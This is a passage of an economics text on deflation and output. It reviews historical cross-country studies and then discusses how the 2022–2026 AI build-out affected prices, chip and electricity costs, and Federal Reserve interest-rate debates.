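A 2 percent inflation target rules out even benign deflation. If output grows 5 percent a year instead of 2, the central bank has to make total spending grow about 7 percent instead of 4, even if falling costs would otherwise have lowered prices harmlessly. The argument that inflation gives central banks room to cut interest rates is also weakest during a productivity boom, because real interest rates are higher then. But governments set the target for all conditions, and productivity growth slowed again after 2004.

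### How asset purchases became a standard tool

The financial crisis of 2008 brought the problem to the United States. By December the Fed had cut its rate to between zero and 0.25 percent. Consumer prices were 0.4 percent lower on average in 2009 than in 2008, the first yearly fall since 1955, mainly because oil had become cheaper.

Bernanke now used many of the tools on his own list. In November 2008 the Fed announced that it would buy up to $600 billion of mortgage bonds and related debt, and in March 2009 it raised the amount and added government bonds. It began further rounds of purchases in 2010 and 2012, the last with no fixed end. The Fed also repeatedly promised to keep its interest rate near zero. It did not put a ceiling on bond yields or buy foreign bonds to weaken the dollar. The Bank of England started buying government bonds in March 2009 and held £375 billion of assets by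 late 2012.

Between August 2008 and December 2013 the American monetary base more than quadrupled, while the money supply grew about 40 percent, total spending about 15 percent and consumer prices about 7 percent. The money supply fell from about nine times the base before the crisis to about three times afterward. Many commentators had predicted that the growth of the base would cause high inflation, but banks were content to hold the extra reserves, on which the Fed had begun to pay interest in October 2008. Bond yields fell when the Fed announced its bond purchases, and consumer prices kept rising. Economists still disagree about how much the purchases helped keep prices rising, since the government also ran large deficits and most people went on expecting inflation of about 2 percent.

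In April 2013 the Bank of Japan, under its new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, promised to double the monetary base within two years to reach its 2 percent inflation target. The yen lost almost a fifth of its value against the dollar that year, and imports became more expensive. By December consumer prices were 1.6 percent higher than a year earlier, but average nominal wages had not risen.

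## What studies of many countries say about deflation and growth

Central banks worried about deflation twice in the early twenty-first century. By 2003 policymakers were less sure that Japan's deflation was a special case (Fung, Ma and McCauley, *Deflation and its challenge to monetary policy in East Asia*, 2003). Consumer prices had also been falling in Argentina, China, Hong Kong, Singapore and Taiwan (Burdekin and Siklos, *Fears of Deflation and the Role of Monetary Policy*, 2004). Central banks worried again in 2014, when inflation in the euro area fell below 1 percent. Few rich countries had gone through a long deflation since the 1930s, so economists turned to older data from many countries.

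Atkeson and Kehoe (2004), in *Deflation and Depression*, studied output and prices in 17 countries over more than a century. They split the data into five-year periods, calling a period a deflation if prices fell on average and a depression if real output fell on average. Between 1929 and 1934, all 16 countries with data had a deflation, and eight of them also had a depression. In the other periods, 65 of the 73 deflations occurred without a depression, and 21 of the 29 depressions occurred without a deflation. They concluded that deflation and depression had hardly any connection outside the 1930s.

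Their definition of a depression is strict. A country that lost 6 percent of its output in two years and then grew 9 percent over the next three would not count, although many people would have lost their jobs. The 21 depressions without deflation were spread over a couple of hundred periods or more, so a depression was probably somewhat more likely during a deflation than at other times. Still, eight depressions with deflation outside the 1930s are too few to be strong evidence of a link.

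### Good, bad and ugly deflations

In the same year Borio and Filardo sorted deflations into three types according to what they cost in lost output:

- A good deflation is the supply-driven kind that comes from rising productivity. Borio and Filardo also described short, mild price falls in ordinary recessions as benign.
- A bad deflation goes with serious economic weakness. Wages and debts fixed in money may be doing the damage, or something else may be, such as a crash in property prices. They put Japan in this group.
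- An ugly deflation feeds on itself, as in the Great Depression.

Filardo and Michael Bordo then applied the same types to two centuries of history in *Deflation and Monetary Policy in a Historical Perspective* (Bordo and Filardo, 2005). The types are useful vocabulary, but researchers cannot use them to test whether deflation does harm, because they usually know how output behaved before they choose the label. It is therefore partly true by definition that good deflations did little damage.

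Borio and Filardo also compared growth in the five years before and after each peak in consumer prices. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, output mostly stayed on its earlier path after prices began to fall. In a comparison of the largest rich economies, the link between falling inflation and slower growth was two to three times as strong when the interwar years were included. They suggested that the harm rises faster than the rate of deflation, because wage rigidity and the zero lower bound matter only once prices fall far enough. Alternatively, the interwar slump may have had other causes, which would make deflation look more harmful than it was.

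Australia in the 1890s supports the second reading. Credit and property prices had boomed. Consumer prices peaked in 1891 and started to fall while the economy was still growing strongly, and the slump came with the banking crisis of 1893.

### Thirty-eight economies since 1870

Borio and Filardo returned to the question with two colleagues and much more data on house and share prices in *The costs of deflations* (Borio, Erdem and colleagues, 2015). The paper covers up to 38 economies from 1870 to 2013. They counted a deflation as persistent if it followed a peak in the price level that was higher than prices in the five years before and the five years after.

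| | 1870–1913 | 1920–1938 | 1947–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of rising consumer prices, all countries | 368 | 282 | 2,374 |
| Years of falling consumer prices, all countries | 294 | 240 | 129 |
| Growth in output per person when prices rose (percent) | 1.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Growth in output per person when prices fell (percent) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Persistent deflations | 33 | 29 | 4 |
| Average yearly price change in them (percent) | −2.5 | −4.0 | −0.6 |

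Over the whole sample, output per person grew 2.7 percent a year when prices rose and 1.5 percent when they fell. The 1930s account for much of that gap. Between 1929 and 1938, output per person grew 3.5 percent a year when prices rose and shrank 0.8 percent when they fell. The rest of the gap arises largely because growth was faster after the Second World War than before 1914, and prices rarely fell after the war. The gap almost disappears within the gold standard period.

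The same pattern appears around the price peaks. Under the gold standard, growth slowed from 1.7 percent a year in the five years before a peak to 1.1 percent in the five years after, a difference that could be due to chance. Between the wars, growth fell from 3.0 percent to −0.6 percent.

Even in the 1930s, similar deflations went with very different losses of output. In the 15 countries for which Borio and colleagues had full data, the median fall in consumer prices between 1929 and 1933 was about 18 percent and the median fall in output about 7 percent. American prices fell by almost a quarter, not far from the median, but American output fell by almost a third, so the American experience is a poor guide to the typical one.

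### House prices and debt

Borio and colleagues suspected that falling house and share prices had done damage that people blamed on falling consumer prices, because the three often fell together. To separate them they estimated

change in growth = c + β₁ × (consumer price peak) + β₂ × (house price peak) + β₃ × (share price peak)

The change in growth is a country's total growth in output per person over the five years after a given year, minus its total growth over the five years before. Each peak variable equals 1 if that price peaked in that year and 0 otherwise, and c is a constant for each country. Total five-year growth was about 11 percentage points lower after a house price peak and about 9 points lower after a share price peak. It was 1 point higher after a consumer price peak, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

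The interwar result on consumer prices is weak evidence because Borio and colleagues had to leave out the periods affected by the two wars, which left only five interwar peaks in consumer prices at the five-year horizon. The large figures for houses and shares do not prove that falling asset prices caused the slumps. Investors sell shares when they expect profits to fall, so share prices can drop because a recession is coming.

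They used the same method to test Fisher's theory that falling prices do most harm when debts are heavy. They found no sign that high public or private debt slowed growth after consumer prices peaked. But after house prices peaked, growth over the next five years was a further 2.7 points lower if private credit stood 10 percent of GDP above its trend.

Borio and colleagues explain the difference by size. In the American crisis of 2008, houses lost about $9.1 trillion in value and shares lost $11.3 trillion. If consumer prices had fallen 1 percent a year for three years, the real value of all public and private debt would have risen by only about $1.1 trillion. Creditors would also have gained what debtors lost, whereas a fall in house prices makes owners poorer without making lenders richer. In Fisher's view, however, the transfer from debtors to creditors itself leads to bankruptcies. The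 data for the years before 1939 are too limited to settle the question, and Borio and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory.

According to a summary on the blog Conversable Economist, the bank had already warned in its 2014 annual report against responding to a good deflation with easy money. Doing so may feed a boom in credit and asset prices, and the collapse of that boom may bring a bad deflation later.

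### Averages that mix two kinds of deflation

The economist Cochrane (2015), in a blog post on the study, made the same distinction between supply and demand, and added that a price change is as likely to be a symptom as a cause. That undermines any simple comparison of growth in years of rising and falling prices. If output grew 4 percent in half of all deflation years because of new machines, and shrank 1 percent in the other half because spending had collapsed, average growth would be 1.5 percent, the same as in the gold standard column of the table, although output did not grow at that rate in any year. Such an average does not show what effect the falling prices had. The shock estimates for 1880 to 1913 were an attempt to separate supply from demand, but they covered only a handful of countries.

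The postwar figures also include only four persistent deflations, two in Japan and one each in China and Hong Kong, and prices in these fell by an average of only 0.6 percent a year. Central banks, no longer tied to gold, usually cut interest rates or bought bonds when they feared that prices would fall, as the Federal Reserve did in 2003 and 2009. The data therefore include only the deflations that central banks failed to prevent or did not mind, and omit any worse ones they prevented. A postwar record without clear harm to growth may be evidence for prompt action as much as for the harmlessness of deflation.

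### Other price indexes

Eichengreen, Park and Shin (2016), in *Deflation in Asia*, objected that failing to find a significant difference does not prove there is none. A test on noisy data with few cases will often miss a real effect. They added producer prices, the prices that farms and factories receive, to an updated version of the same data. They counted five persistent postwar deflations in consumer prices and 29 in producer prices.

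From 1947 on, output per person grew 2.1 percent a year when producer prices fell and 2.8 percent when they rose by less than 10 percent. With consumer prices the gap was smaller and could be due to chance. It widened to 0.8 points without the years up to 1949, when governments were lifting wartime controls and both growth and prices swung wildly. Low and high inflation were counted separately because inflation above 10 percent also slowed growth, so combining them made deflation look better by comparison. The link with producer prices remained after allowing for house and share prices. In years when producer prices fell or rose by less than 1 percent, a fall that was 8 points steeper went with growth about 1 point lower.

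These results deserve weight, but producer prices are a poor measure of the overall price level. They cover few services and a lot of oil, metal and grain, which become cheaper when a world recession cuts demand. Slow growth may therefore have lowered producer prices more often than falling producer prices slowed growth. In postwar years when consumer prices fell, consumer and producer prices moved together only weakly, with a correlation of 0.14. Eichengreen and colleagues describe the overall evidence as mixed.

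China's producer prices had fallen for 47 months in a row by February 2016. Many economists had seen nothing wrong with cheaper Chinese goods while producers' productivity was growing about 6 percent a year, because firms could cut prices and keep their profit margins. That view became harder to defend as productivity growth slowed.

### Does the relationship bend?

A straight line fitted to all the data will be nearly flat if growth is faster under moderate inflation than under deflation, but slower under very high inflation. Benhabib and Spiegel (2006), in *Moderate Inflation and the Deflation-Depression Link*, re-examined the countries that Kehoe and Atkeson had studied, and allowed the relationship between inflation and growth to change with the inflation rate. They found that growth was higher when inflation was higher, at negative and moderate rates of inflation.

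Dorval and Smith (2013), in *Interwar Inflation, Unexpected Inflation, and Output Growth*, studied the interwar years using quarterly consumer prices for 26 countries. Relative to each country's own average, output grew faster in years of higher inflation. When they measured inflation with wholesale prices, output fell more in a deflation than it rose in an inflation of the same size.

Dorval and Smith also tested whether only unexpected price changes mattered. For each country they forecast inflation a year ahead from the latest inflation rate and price level. In the United States, a 10 percent fall in prices this year lowered the inflation forecast for next year by about 4 percentage points, so people using such a rule would have expected part of the next fall. Dorval and Smith found little evidence that the unexpected part explained the link between deflation and output. This fits Borio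 and Filardo's earlier point that expected and unexpected deflation can both do harm, even at the same time.

### Old prices and their errors

Many of the deflations classed as harmless took place in the nineteenth century, when price data were poor. American consumer price estimates rely on Vermont farmers' records for parts of the century, and on straight lines drawn between two dates for the 1880s. Kaufmann's *Is Deflation Costly After All?* (2020) showed that such errors make deflation look less harmful than it was.

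One reason is that researchers put some years in the wrong group. Suppose output grows 8 percent when prices rise and 2 percent when they fall, but a fifth of the years in each group belong in the other. Researchers will then measure average growth of 6.8 percent for inflation (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2) and 3.2 percent for deflation (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8), a gap of 3.6 points instead of 6.

The other reason is that historians often calculate real output by dividing total spending by a price index. If spending rose 2 percent and prices rose 1 percent, real output grew about 1 percent. If the index wrongly shows that prices fell 3 percent, the same year appears to have had deflation and 5 percent growth.

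To avoid the second problem, Kaufmann measured American activity by industrial production, which historians had estimated from physical quantities. To reduce the first, he compared the consumer price index with one he built from wholesale prices. The two indexes differed on whether prices had risen or fallen in 29 of the 100 years from 1800 to 1899. With the consumer index alone, industrial production grew 6.5 percent a year when prices rose and 4.5 percent when they fell. Correcting for errors by using both indexes widened the gap from 2 percentage points to 4.5, or to 7.6 if the two indexes tended to contain the same errors. In Britain, unemployment was 2 points higher in deflation years before the correction and 2.7 to 4 points higher after it.

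The largest of these estimates depends on an assumption about how often both indexes are wrong together, which Kaufmann based on modern data processed with the old methods. The direction of the error is more certain than its size. Even after the correction, American industrial production grew by 2 to 3 percent a year in deflation years. His work also does not separate supply from demand, so a bank panic that lowered both prices and production would add to the measured harm from deflation. Deflation years were probably worse than Borio and colleagues' figures suggest, though seldom disastrous outside the 1930s.

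### A shock outside the range of the data

If output grew 30 percent a year while total spending grew 5 percent, prices would fall about 19 percent a year (1.05 ÷ 1.30 = 0.81). The persistent deflations in Borio and colleagues' data averaged 3 percent a year, and even in the deflation years of 1930 to 1933 prices fell 5.4 percent on average. None of these studies describes a country where prices fell by nearly a fifth each year while output boomed.

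Extending the estimates beyond the data would not be very informative here. At the rate Eichengreen and colleagues found for producer prices, a 19 percent fall would reduce growth by about 2.4 points, but their estimate comes largely from years when falling prices accompanied weak demand. In this example, fast growth lowers prices.

The comparison between debts and house prices also depends on how fast prices fall. Deflation of 1 percent a year for three years added $1.1 trillion to the real value of American debts. At 19 percent a year, it would have added about $32 trillion, well above the $20.4 trillion that owners of houses and shares lost in the 2008 crisis. Many debtors whose own productivity had not risen would default, and samples of mild deflations can't show how many banks would fail as a result.

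Past deflations may also be a poor guide to interest rates. Borio and Filardo found that short-term rates rarely came close to zero before the 1930s. Central banks under the gold standard, unlike modern ones, did not cut rates just because prices were falling. People also adjusted their expectations slowly. Interest rates and inflation were almost unrelated between 1863 and 1913, but had a correlation of about 0.7 between 1960 and 2001. In a modern deflation, lenders and borrowers would probably expect further price falls sooner. That would surprise new borrowers less but push interest rates toward zero faster, unless the boom itself kept real rates high.

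The data are more informative about what might happen to asset prices. The technology booms of the 1920s and the late 1990s both ended in stock market crashes, and a much larger gain in productivity could produce a larger boom. Borio and colleagues' results suggest watching share prices, house prices and the credit behind them more closely than consumer prices.

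## Prices and productivity during the AI build-out, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when American consumer prices were about 7 percent higher than a year earlier. Inflation was already falling, and by January 2026 it was down to 2.4 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). It then rose to 4.2 percent in May, according to *Consumer Price Index CPI May 2026* (2026), and was still about 4 percent in October. During these four years the price of using AI fell faster than the price of computing ever had, but in 2026 the computers, chips and electricity that AI depends on became more expensive.

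### What AI costs to use

AI companies sell access to their models by the token, a piece of text averaging about three quarters of a word. A model as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022. By October 2024 the cheapest model that matched it cost 7 cents, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured how fast prices fell on several tests in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). It took scores that earlier models had reached and found the cheapest model that could match each score at later dates. The price of matching a score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50-fold. The price of matching the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, so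 answers that cost $1 would have cost 2.5 cents a year later. The fastest falls were measured over short periods and may not last. Even a 9-fold fall is a drop of 89 percent a year, compared with 52 percent a year for the cost of computing in the fastest decade that Nordhaus measured.

Most customers' bills did not fall this much. Many people switch to the newest model when it comes out, and newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If a token costs a third as much but the model uses ten times as many, the answer costs more than three times as much. Warsh (2026), in *In Our Time*, a speech to central bankers at Jackson Hole that August, cited reports that the two leading AI companies were selling tokens at a rate of more than $100 billion a year, over six times as much as a year earlier. If everything they sold had become 40 times cheaper, customers would have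 bought more than 240 times as much. More likely, much of the money went on abilities that nobody could buy a year before, so there is no earlier price to compare.

Cheaper tokens have little direct effect on the price level. Sales of $100 billion equal about 0.3 percent of American GDP, and many of the buyers are firms, whose purchases do not count in the consumer price index. An index that followed only the price of a subscription would also miss improvements in quality. A ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month in both 2023 and 2025, but the 2025 subscription gave access to a far better model. Cheaper AI can lower the price level mainly by helping firms make other things with less labor and equipment.

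Warsh, who became chairman of the Federal Reserve in May 2026, also asked whether older models will eventually sell for what they cost to run while customers pay more and more for the best ones. If so, total spending on AI could keep rising for years even as the price of any given ability collapses.

### Computers, phones and electricity

American computer prices rose nearly 10 percent in the year to September 2026 after falling for years (Rugaber, *Inflation runs hotter than expected*, 2026). The official index adjusts for quality, so the increase does not come from people buying better machines. Over the three months to October, prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annualized rate of 25 percent (EconoTimes, *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace*, 2026).

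Smartphone prices rose 1.4 percent between September and October, the largest monthly increase on record, and television prices rose 3.3 percent, according to *As higher prices seep into broader economy, Fed officials consider faster hikes* (Rugaber, 2026). Electricity prices rose 0.9 percent, the largest increase since April. The table shows how much each change added to the consumer price index.

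| October 2026 | Share of the index (percent) | Price change in the month (percent) | Effect on the index (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and related equipment | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Smartphones | at most 0.43 | 1.4 | at most 0.006 |
| Televisions | 0.11 | 3.3 | 0.004 |
| Electricity | about 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.02 |

Together these items directly added about 0.03 points to an index that rose 0.4 percent, or less than a tenth of the month's inflation. Gasoline, by contrast, cost over 37 percent more than a year earlier, mainly because of the war with Iran. It makes up about 3 percent of the index, so it added about 1.1 points to yearly inflation.

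There is good evidence that data centers drove up the cost of chips, although price data alone do not show why a price rose. AI processors need a special kind of memory, which the same few manufacturers make on the same production lines as the ordinary memory in laptops and phones. It takes about three times as much silicon as the same amount of ordinary memory, so a factory that switches wafers to AI memory loses about three gigabytes of ordinary memory for each gigabyte it gains. New factories take years to build, and laptop makers cannot do without memory, so a small shortage raises the price a lot. In February 2026 the market researcher TrendForce expected contract prices of ordinary memory to almost double within a quarter. If memory makes up 15 percent of the cost of a laptop, a doubling of memory prices raises that cost by 15 percent.

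The timing supports this explanation. Fed governor Christopher Waller, quoted in *Fed’s Waller and Logan signal readiness to hike higher and faster* (Hoffman, 2026), described a staff study of comments in surveys of purchasing managers. The study's index of pressure on high-tech prices rose in December 2025 and again in January 2026, and the prices rose in February. Overall inflation was still low in January, so the pressure on chips came before the spring's jump in inflation. Tariffs may also have raised the prices of electronics, many of which the United States imports.

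PJM, which runs the power grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions to set in advance what it will pay power plants to be available when demand is high. These payments came to $14.7 billion for the year from June 2025. PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the auction without existing and forecast demand from data centers and got a total $9.3 billion lower. By that estimate, data centers accounted for about 63 percent of the cost, which utilities pass on to their customers. The estimate covers only one region and one part of the electricity bill, and fuel costs and repairs to old power lines may matter more elsewhere.

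Data centers also raised the price of copper and power equipment, which other industries buy. The effect of data centers on inflation is therefore larger than the table shows, though it is hard to say by how much. Lorie Logan, the president of the Dallas Fed, pointed out that prices were also rising quickly for doctor's visits, childcare, restaurant meals and hotel stays, which have little to do with chips.

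### Inflation, output and money in autumn 2026

The Fed bases its inflation target on the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which covers more kinds of spending than the CPI and puts less weight on housing. Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026) gives the newest figures for PCE prices and output.

| United States | Percent |
|---|---|
| PCE price index, year to October 2026 | 3.8 |
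| The same without food and energy | 3.3 |
| Consumer price index, year to October 2026 (estimate) | 4.0 |
| Real output, third quarter of 2026, yearly rate | 4.3 |
| Output per hour outside farming, yearly average over about two years to early 2026 | 2.6 |
| Money supply (M2), year to early 2026 (approximate) | 4.5 |
| Federal Reserve's interest rate since September 2026 | 3.75 to 4.00 |

The CPI figure is an outside economist's estimate, because a government shutdown in October 2025 left no data to compare with.

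Over the year to early 2026, the money supply grew about 4.5 percent and velocity rose 1.5 percent, so total spending grew about 6 percent. Output would have had to grow just as fast to keep prices level. Output per hour grew 2.6 percent, well above the 1.5 percent average of the 2010s but less than half the output growth needed to keep prices level. So far, there has been no general fall in prices like the one the entrepreneur Elon Musk forecasts.

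AI may not have caused the faster productivity growth. Mary Daly, the president of the San Francisco Fed, said in February 2026 that most studies of the whole economy had found little effect from AI so far. She compared banks that use AI to check loan applications, but otherwise process them as before, with a factory that replaces its steam engine with an electric motor and leaves the machines where they stood. Such changes bring only small gains. Anna Paulson, the president of the Philadelphia Fed, suggested in March that some of the recent growth may be left over from the pandemic, when firms short of workers found ways to manage with fewer. In that case, she expects productivity growth to fall back to between 1 and 1.5 percent a year.

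### Why prices can rise first

During the internet boom, the Fed's staff warned that faster productivity growth can raise demand before it raises supply. The same can happen with data centers. Suppose an economy can produce $1,000 billion of goods a year at today's prices, and people spend exactly that. For three years, firms also spend $20 billion a year on data centers. Output starts to rise in the third year and rises further in the fourth.

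| Billions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spending | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Spending on data centers | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Output at the starting prices | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,030 |
| Price level (start = 100) | 102.0 | 102.0 | 101.0 | 97.1 |

In this example, prices rise 2 percent at once and then fall almost 5 percent from their peak. It assumes that the economy has no idle workers, that the central bank does nothing, and that firms do not cut other investment to pay for the data centers. It also leaves out imports. Many of the chips come from Taiwan and South Korea, so part of the extra spending goes abroad, where it raises the world price of chips rather than American wages.

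Firms have to finance the extra $20 billion a year. If they borrow it from banks, M rises. If they sell bonds to a pension fund, idle deposits go to builders and chipmakers, so V rises. Both were probably happening in 2026. Warsh told the Jackson Hole audience that business loans were growing, banks' lending standards were on the easier side, and companies were selling large amounts of bonds. Investment in equipment and intangible assets such as software had grown about 9 percent in a year, and he attributed more than half of the growth in business investment in 2026 to AI.

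Shareholders may also add to the spending, as Greenspan worried in 2000. Profits at S&P 500 companies had grown more than 20 percent in a year.

In *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* (2024), Aldasoro, Doerr and two colleagues, most of the four at the Bank for International Settlements, modelled how AI's effect on prices depends on expectations. They divided the economy into industries that buy from one another and estimated how exposed each one is to AI. They then raised productivity permanently, by more in the more exposed industries, and worked out the path of prices under two assumptions about expectations.

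In one version, households and firms do not foresee any of the gains. Costs fall, but nobody has raised their spending in advance, so inflation falls at first. As incomes then rise, people consume more and firms invest to meet the demand, which makes inflation moderately higher than it would otherwise have been.

In the other version, people know from the start that they will be richer. Inflation rises immediately because households consume more and firms begin investing for larger markets while most of the extra output is still years off. The long-run productivity gain is the same in both versions, so the forecast for inflation in the early years depends on what people believe about AI as well as on what it can do.

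In the model, the same gain in overall productivity raises output twice as much if AI improves industries that make consumer goods and services as if it improves those that make investment goods, because of how industries buy from one another.

The United States in 2026 looks more like the version with foresight, at least for companies, which would not spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers without expecting a return. Household expectations are less clear. Xinhua reports that households saved only 4.1 percent of their income in October, and many were gloomy about the cost of living. They may have saved little because they expected to be richer, or because they were struggling with the price of fuel and food. People who expect AI to take their jobs would save more if they could afford to, which would hold prices down.

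Aldasoro and colleagues model AI as a productivity gain that requires no build-out. The real boom adds demand for chips, copper and power plants, so their model probably understates the early rise in prices.

### The Fed raises its rate

In September 2026 the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by a quarter point, its first increase in three years. It left the rate unchanged on October 28, though Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, voted for another increase. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed minutes*, reports that nearly all officials at that meeting expected to raise the rate by a quarter point in December. A vast majority worried that inflation could persist even if gasoline prices kept falling and the effects of tariffs and data center construction faded.

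Investors expect a quarter-point rate increase at the meeting of December 8 and 9. Waller wants half a point. He noted that inflation excluding food and energy had run at an annual rate of about 3.5 percent for three months, and that businesses increasingly believed their customers would accept price increases of about 3 percent. John Williams of the New York Fed saw no need for "dramatic action".

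The Fed's rate looks low by most measures. John Taylor's rule gives about 6 percent if inflation is 3.3 percent and the output gap is zero, while the actual rate is about 3.9 percent. Subtracting inflation leaves a real rate of about 0.6 percent, compared with around 3 percent in 1997, when Alan Greenspan was waiting for a productivity boom. The real rate is somewhat higher for people who expect lower inflation next year.

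### Warsh's case and how it changed

Warsh had made a different argument before taking office. In December 2025 he called AI "the most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes", as quoted in GlobeSt's *Trump's Fed Pick Faces Skepticism Over AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Market Realist's *Trump's Fed chair pick says AI can help reduce interest rates* (2026) reports that he argued the boom would restrain inflation and so allow the Fed to keep cutting interest rates. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supported the idea. At his confirmation hearing, however, Warsh acknowledged that the Fed did not have the data to count on such an outcome, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Reserve Nominee Warsh Says AI Is Reshaping the Economy*.

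As Federal Reserve chairman, Warsh set up a task force on productivity and jobs. Its leaders, according to the Fed's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026), are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at the AI company Anthropic. The economist Ethan Harris was unimpressed, writing in *My Warsh decoder ring* that the three already shared Warsh's view. He also quotes Warsh saying that productivity-led growth is "not something that we fear", and objects that nobody on the Fed's committee had ever feared it. Warsh had stopped arguing openly for rate cuts but, in Harris's view, had kept the reasoning behind them.

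That reading fits events earlier in the summer better than those of August. At Jackson Hole, Warsh said AI could be "a new factor of production" alongside labor and capital, but he mostly raised questions about it, including whether and when it would raise productivity across the economy and whether it would compete with workers or complement them. He said that the task force's advice would have no bearing on current decisions and that the Fed's main focus should now be on prices. He had found that 54 percent of the PCE index's 199 components had risen more than 3 percent in a year, compared with 32 percent in the two decades before the pandemic. He held the central bank responsible for more than five years of high inflation. He also said that "money matters", and that the Fed should watch the money created by banks as well as its own. The rate rise followed within weeks.

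Supporters still interpreted the speech as an argument for faster growth. The Washington Examiner's *Kevin Warsh just challenged the Fed’s artificial speed limit on US growth* (2026) described it as a challenge to old assumptions about how fast the economy can grow without inflation.

By November Warsh was speaking more about what could go wrong. In San Francisco he said that AI could speed up the discovery of new ideas, which could keep growth well above its long-run average. He used the term "super intelligence", or SI, which an executive order by President Trump now requires in Fed texts. He also warned that automation could raise unemployment, that criminals could use the technology against critical infrastructure, and that share prices could fall if the returns on data centers disappoint. *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026)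 reports that the Fed's staff had begun working through such scenarios, which Warsh described as illustrations, not forecasts.

Warsh did not mention inflation, although many of his colleagues were blaming data centers for part of it, as Rugaber (2026) noted in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*. He has therefore neither withdrawn the claim that AI will restrain prices nor relied on it in setting interest rates.

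### The replies

His colleagues generally accept that higher productivity lowers costs, but they doubt that it is a reason for low interest rates now. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said in November that if AI raises productivity growth permanently, firms will want to borrow more to invest, which would push up interest rates even if inflation declined.

Paulson quantified this argument in March. She described three paths for productivity growth after the next few years and gave, for each, the interest rate that would neither stimulate nor restrain the economy with inflation at 2 percent. The last column shows that rate minus the 2 percent inflation.

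| Path | Long-run productivity growth (percent a year) | Neutral interest rate (percent) | Neutral real rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: recent gains fade | 1 to 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Medium: a surge from AI, then normal growth | about 2.25 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| High: AI raises growth for good | noticeably above 2.25 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The Fed's real rate of about 0.6 percent is close to neutral only on the low path. The more someone expects from AI, the more stimulative the present rate looks, which is the opposite of what Warsh concluded before his appointment. The neutral rates are judgments based on Fed officials' projections, and Paulson stresses that nobody can observe them, but the direction of the effect does not depend on their exact values.

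Paulson's other reply concerns the comparison with the 1990s, on which the case for patience relies heavily. Greenspan could wait because inflation was close to 2 percent and the public trusted the Fed to act if it rose. When Paulson spoke, inflation was 2.8 percent and had been above the target for years. A central bank cannot distinguish productivity growth from overheating in real time, so she would wait and see if inflation were on target but give more weight to the danger of overheating if it were above. By November she thought temporary factors did not fully explain the high inflation, though she still favored gradual interest rate increases.

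Daly has moved in a similar direction. In February she drew on Greenspan's example but warned against treating the 1990s as a guide to AI. In November she was leaning toward further rate increases because she feared companies were becoming more willing to pass on higher costs.

Others emphasize the build-out itself. Waller said the staff's work gave him no reason to think that the effects of the build-out or energy on prices would fade soon. *Fed officials flag AI boom as inflation driver before October vote* (Almazora, 2026) reports that officials increasingly treat AI investment as a lasting source of inflation. "Lasting" may be too strong, since construction adds to inflation only while spending on it keeps growing. If firms spend $400 billion on data centers in each of two years, the second year's spending keeps prices high but does not push them up further.

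Warsh may still be right about the end of the decade. In the four-year example above, prices end up lower than they began, and the Fed could then cut its rate to keep inflation at 2 percent. But his critics have the better argument about 2026, because the data show the extra demand but little of the extra supply.

### Falling factory prices in China

China has been automating its factories faster than any other country, and its factory prices were lower than a year earlier in every month from October 2022 to January 2026. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, more than in the rest of the world combined, and about two million in use there.

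| China, percent per year, approximate | 1997–2002 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Real output | 8.3 | 5.1 |
| Money supply | 15 | 8.5 |
| Total spending | 8.8 | 4.3 |
| Price of all output | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| Consumer prices | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Factory prices | −1.4 | −2.6 |

Chinese manufacturers clearly became better at making batteries and electric cars, and their lower costs explain some of the fall in prices. But in much of industry, costs must have fallen by less than prices, because industrial profits fell in 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to official figures, and makers of solar panels sold them at a loss.

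Excess capacity better explains the falling prices in those industries. When the property market began to collapse in 2021, banks and local governments steered credit toward manufacturing, and several provinces backed companies in the same fashionable fields. Factories used 77.5 percent of their capacity in 2021 and 74.4 percent in 2025. A firm with idle machines will accept any price that covers its materials and wages, since the machines are already paid for. Robots make this worse because they replace wages, which a firm can cut when sales are poor, with a fixed cost.

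Excess capacity in some industries explains why their prices fell relative to others, but not why the price of all output fell. Total spending grew about half as fast as in the late 1990s. Families had put most of their savings into apartments, which were losing value, and many responded by saving more. Money wages in the better-paid part of the urban economy rose only 2.8 percent in 2024, compared with about 14 percent a year in the earlier deflation, so existing debts are harder to repay this time.

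Weak demand therefore seems to be the main reason the overall price level fell, while automation and excess capacity help explain why the prices of factory goods fell most. The case for weak demand would be even stronger if output has grown less than the official figures show. Rhodium Group, an American research firm, estimated that the economy grew 2.5 to 3 percent in 2025, about half the official rate.

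China uses fiat money, and its central bank could still cut its main interest rate, which was 1.4 percent at the end of 2025. The money supply grew 8.5 percent a year, almost twice as fast as spending, because households and firms kept much of the new money in the bank. The government could have spent more or paid more to households, but until recently it preferred to support industry.

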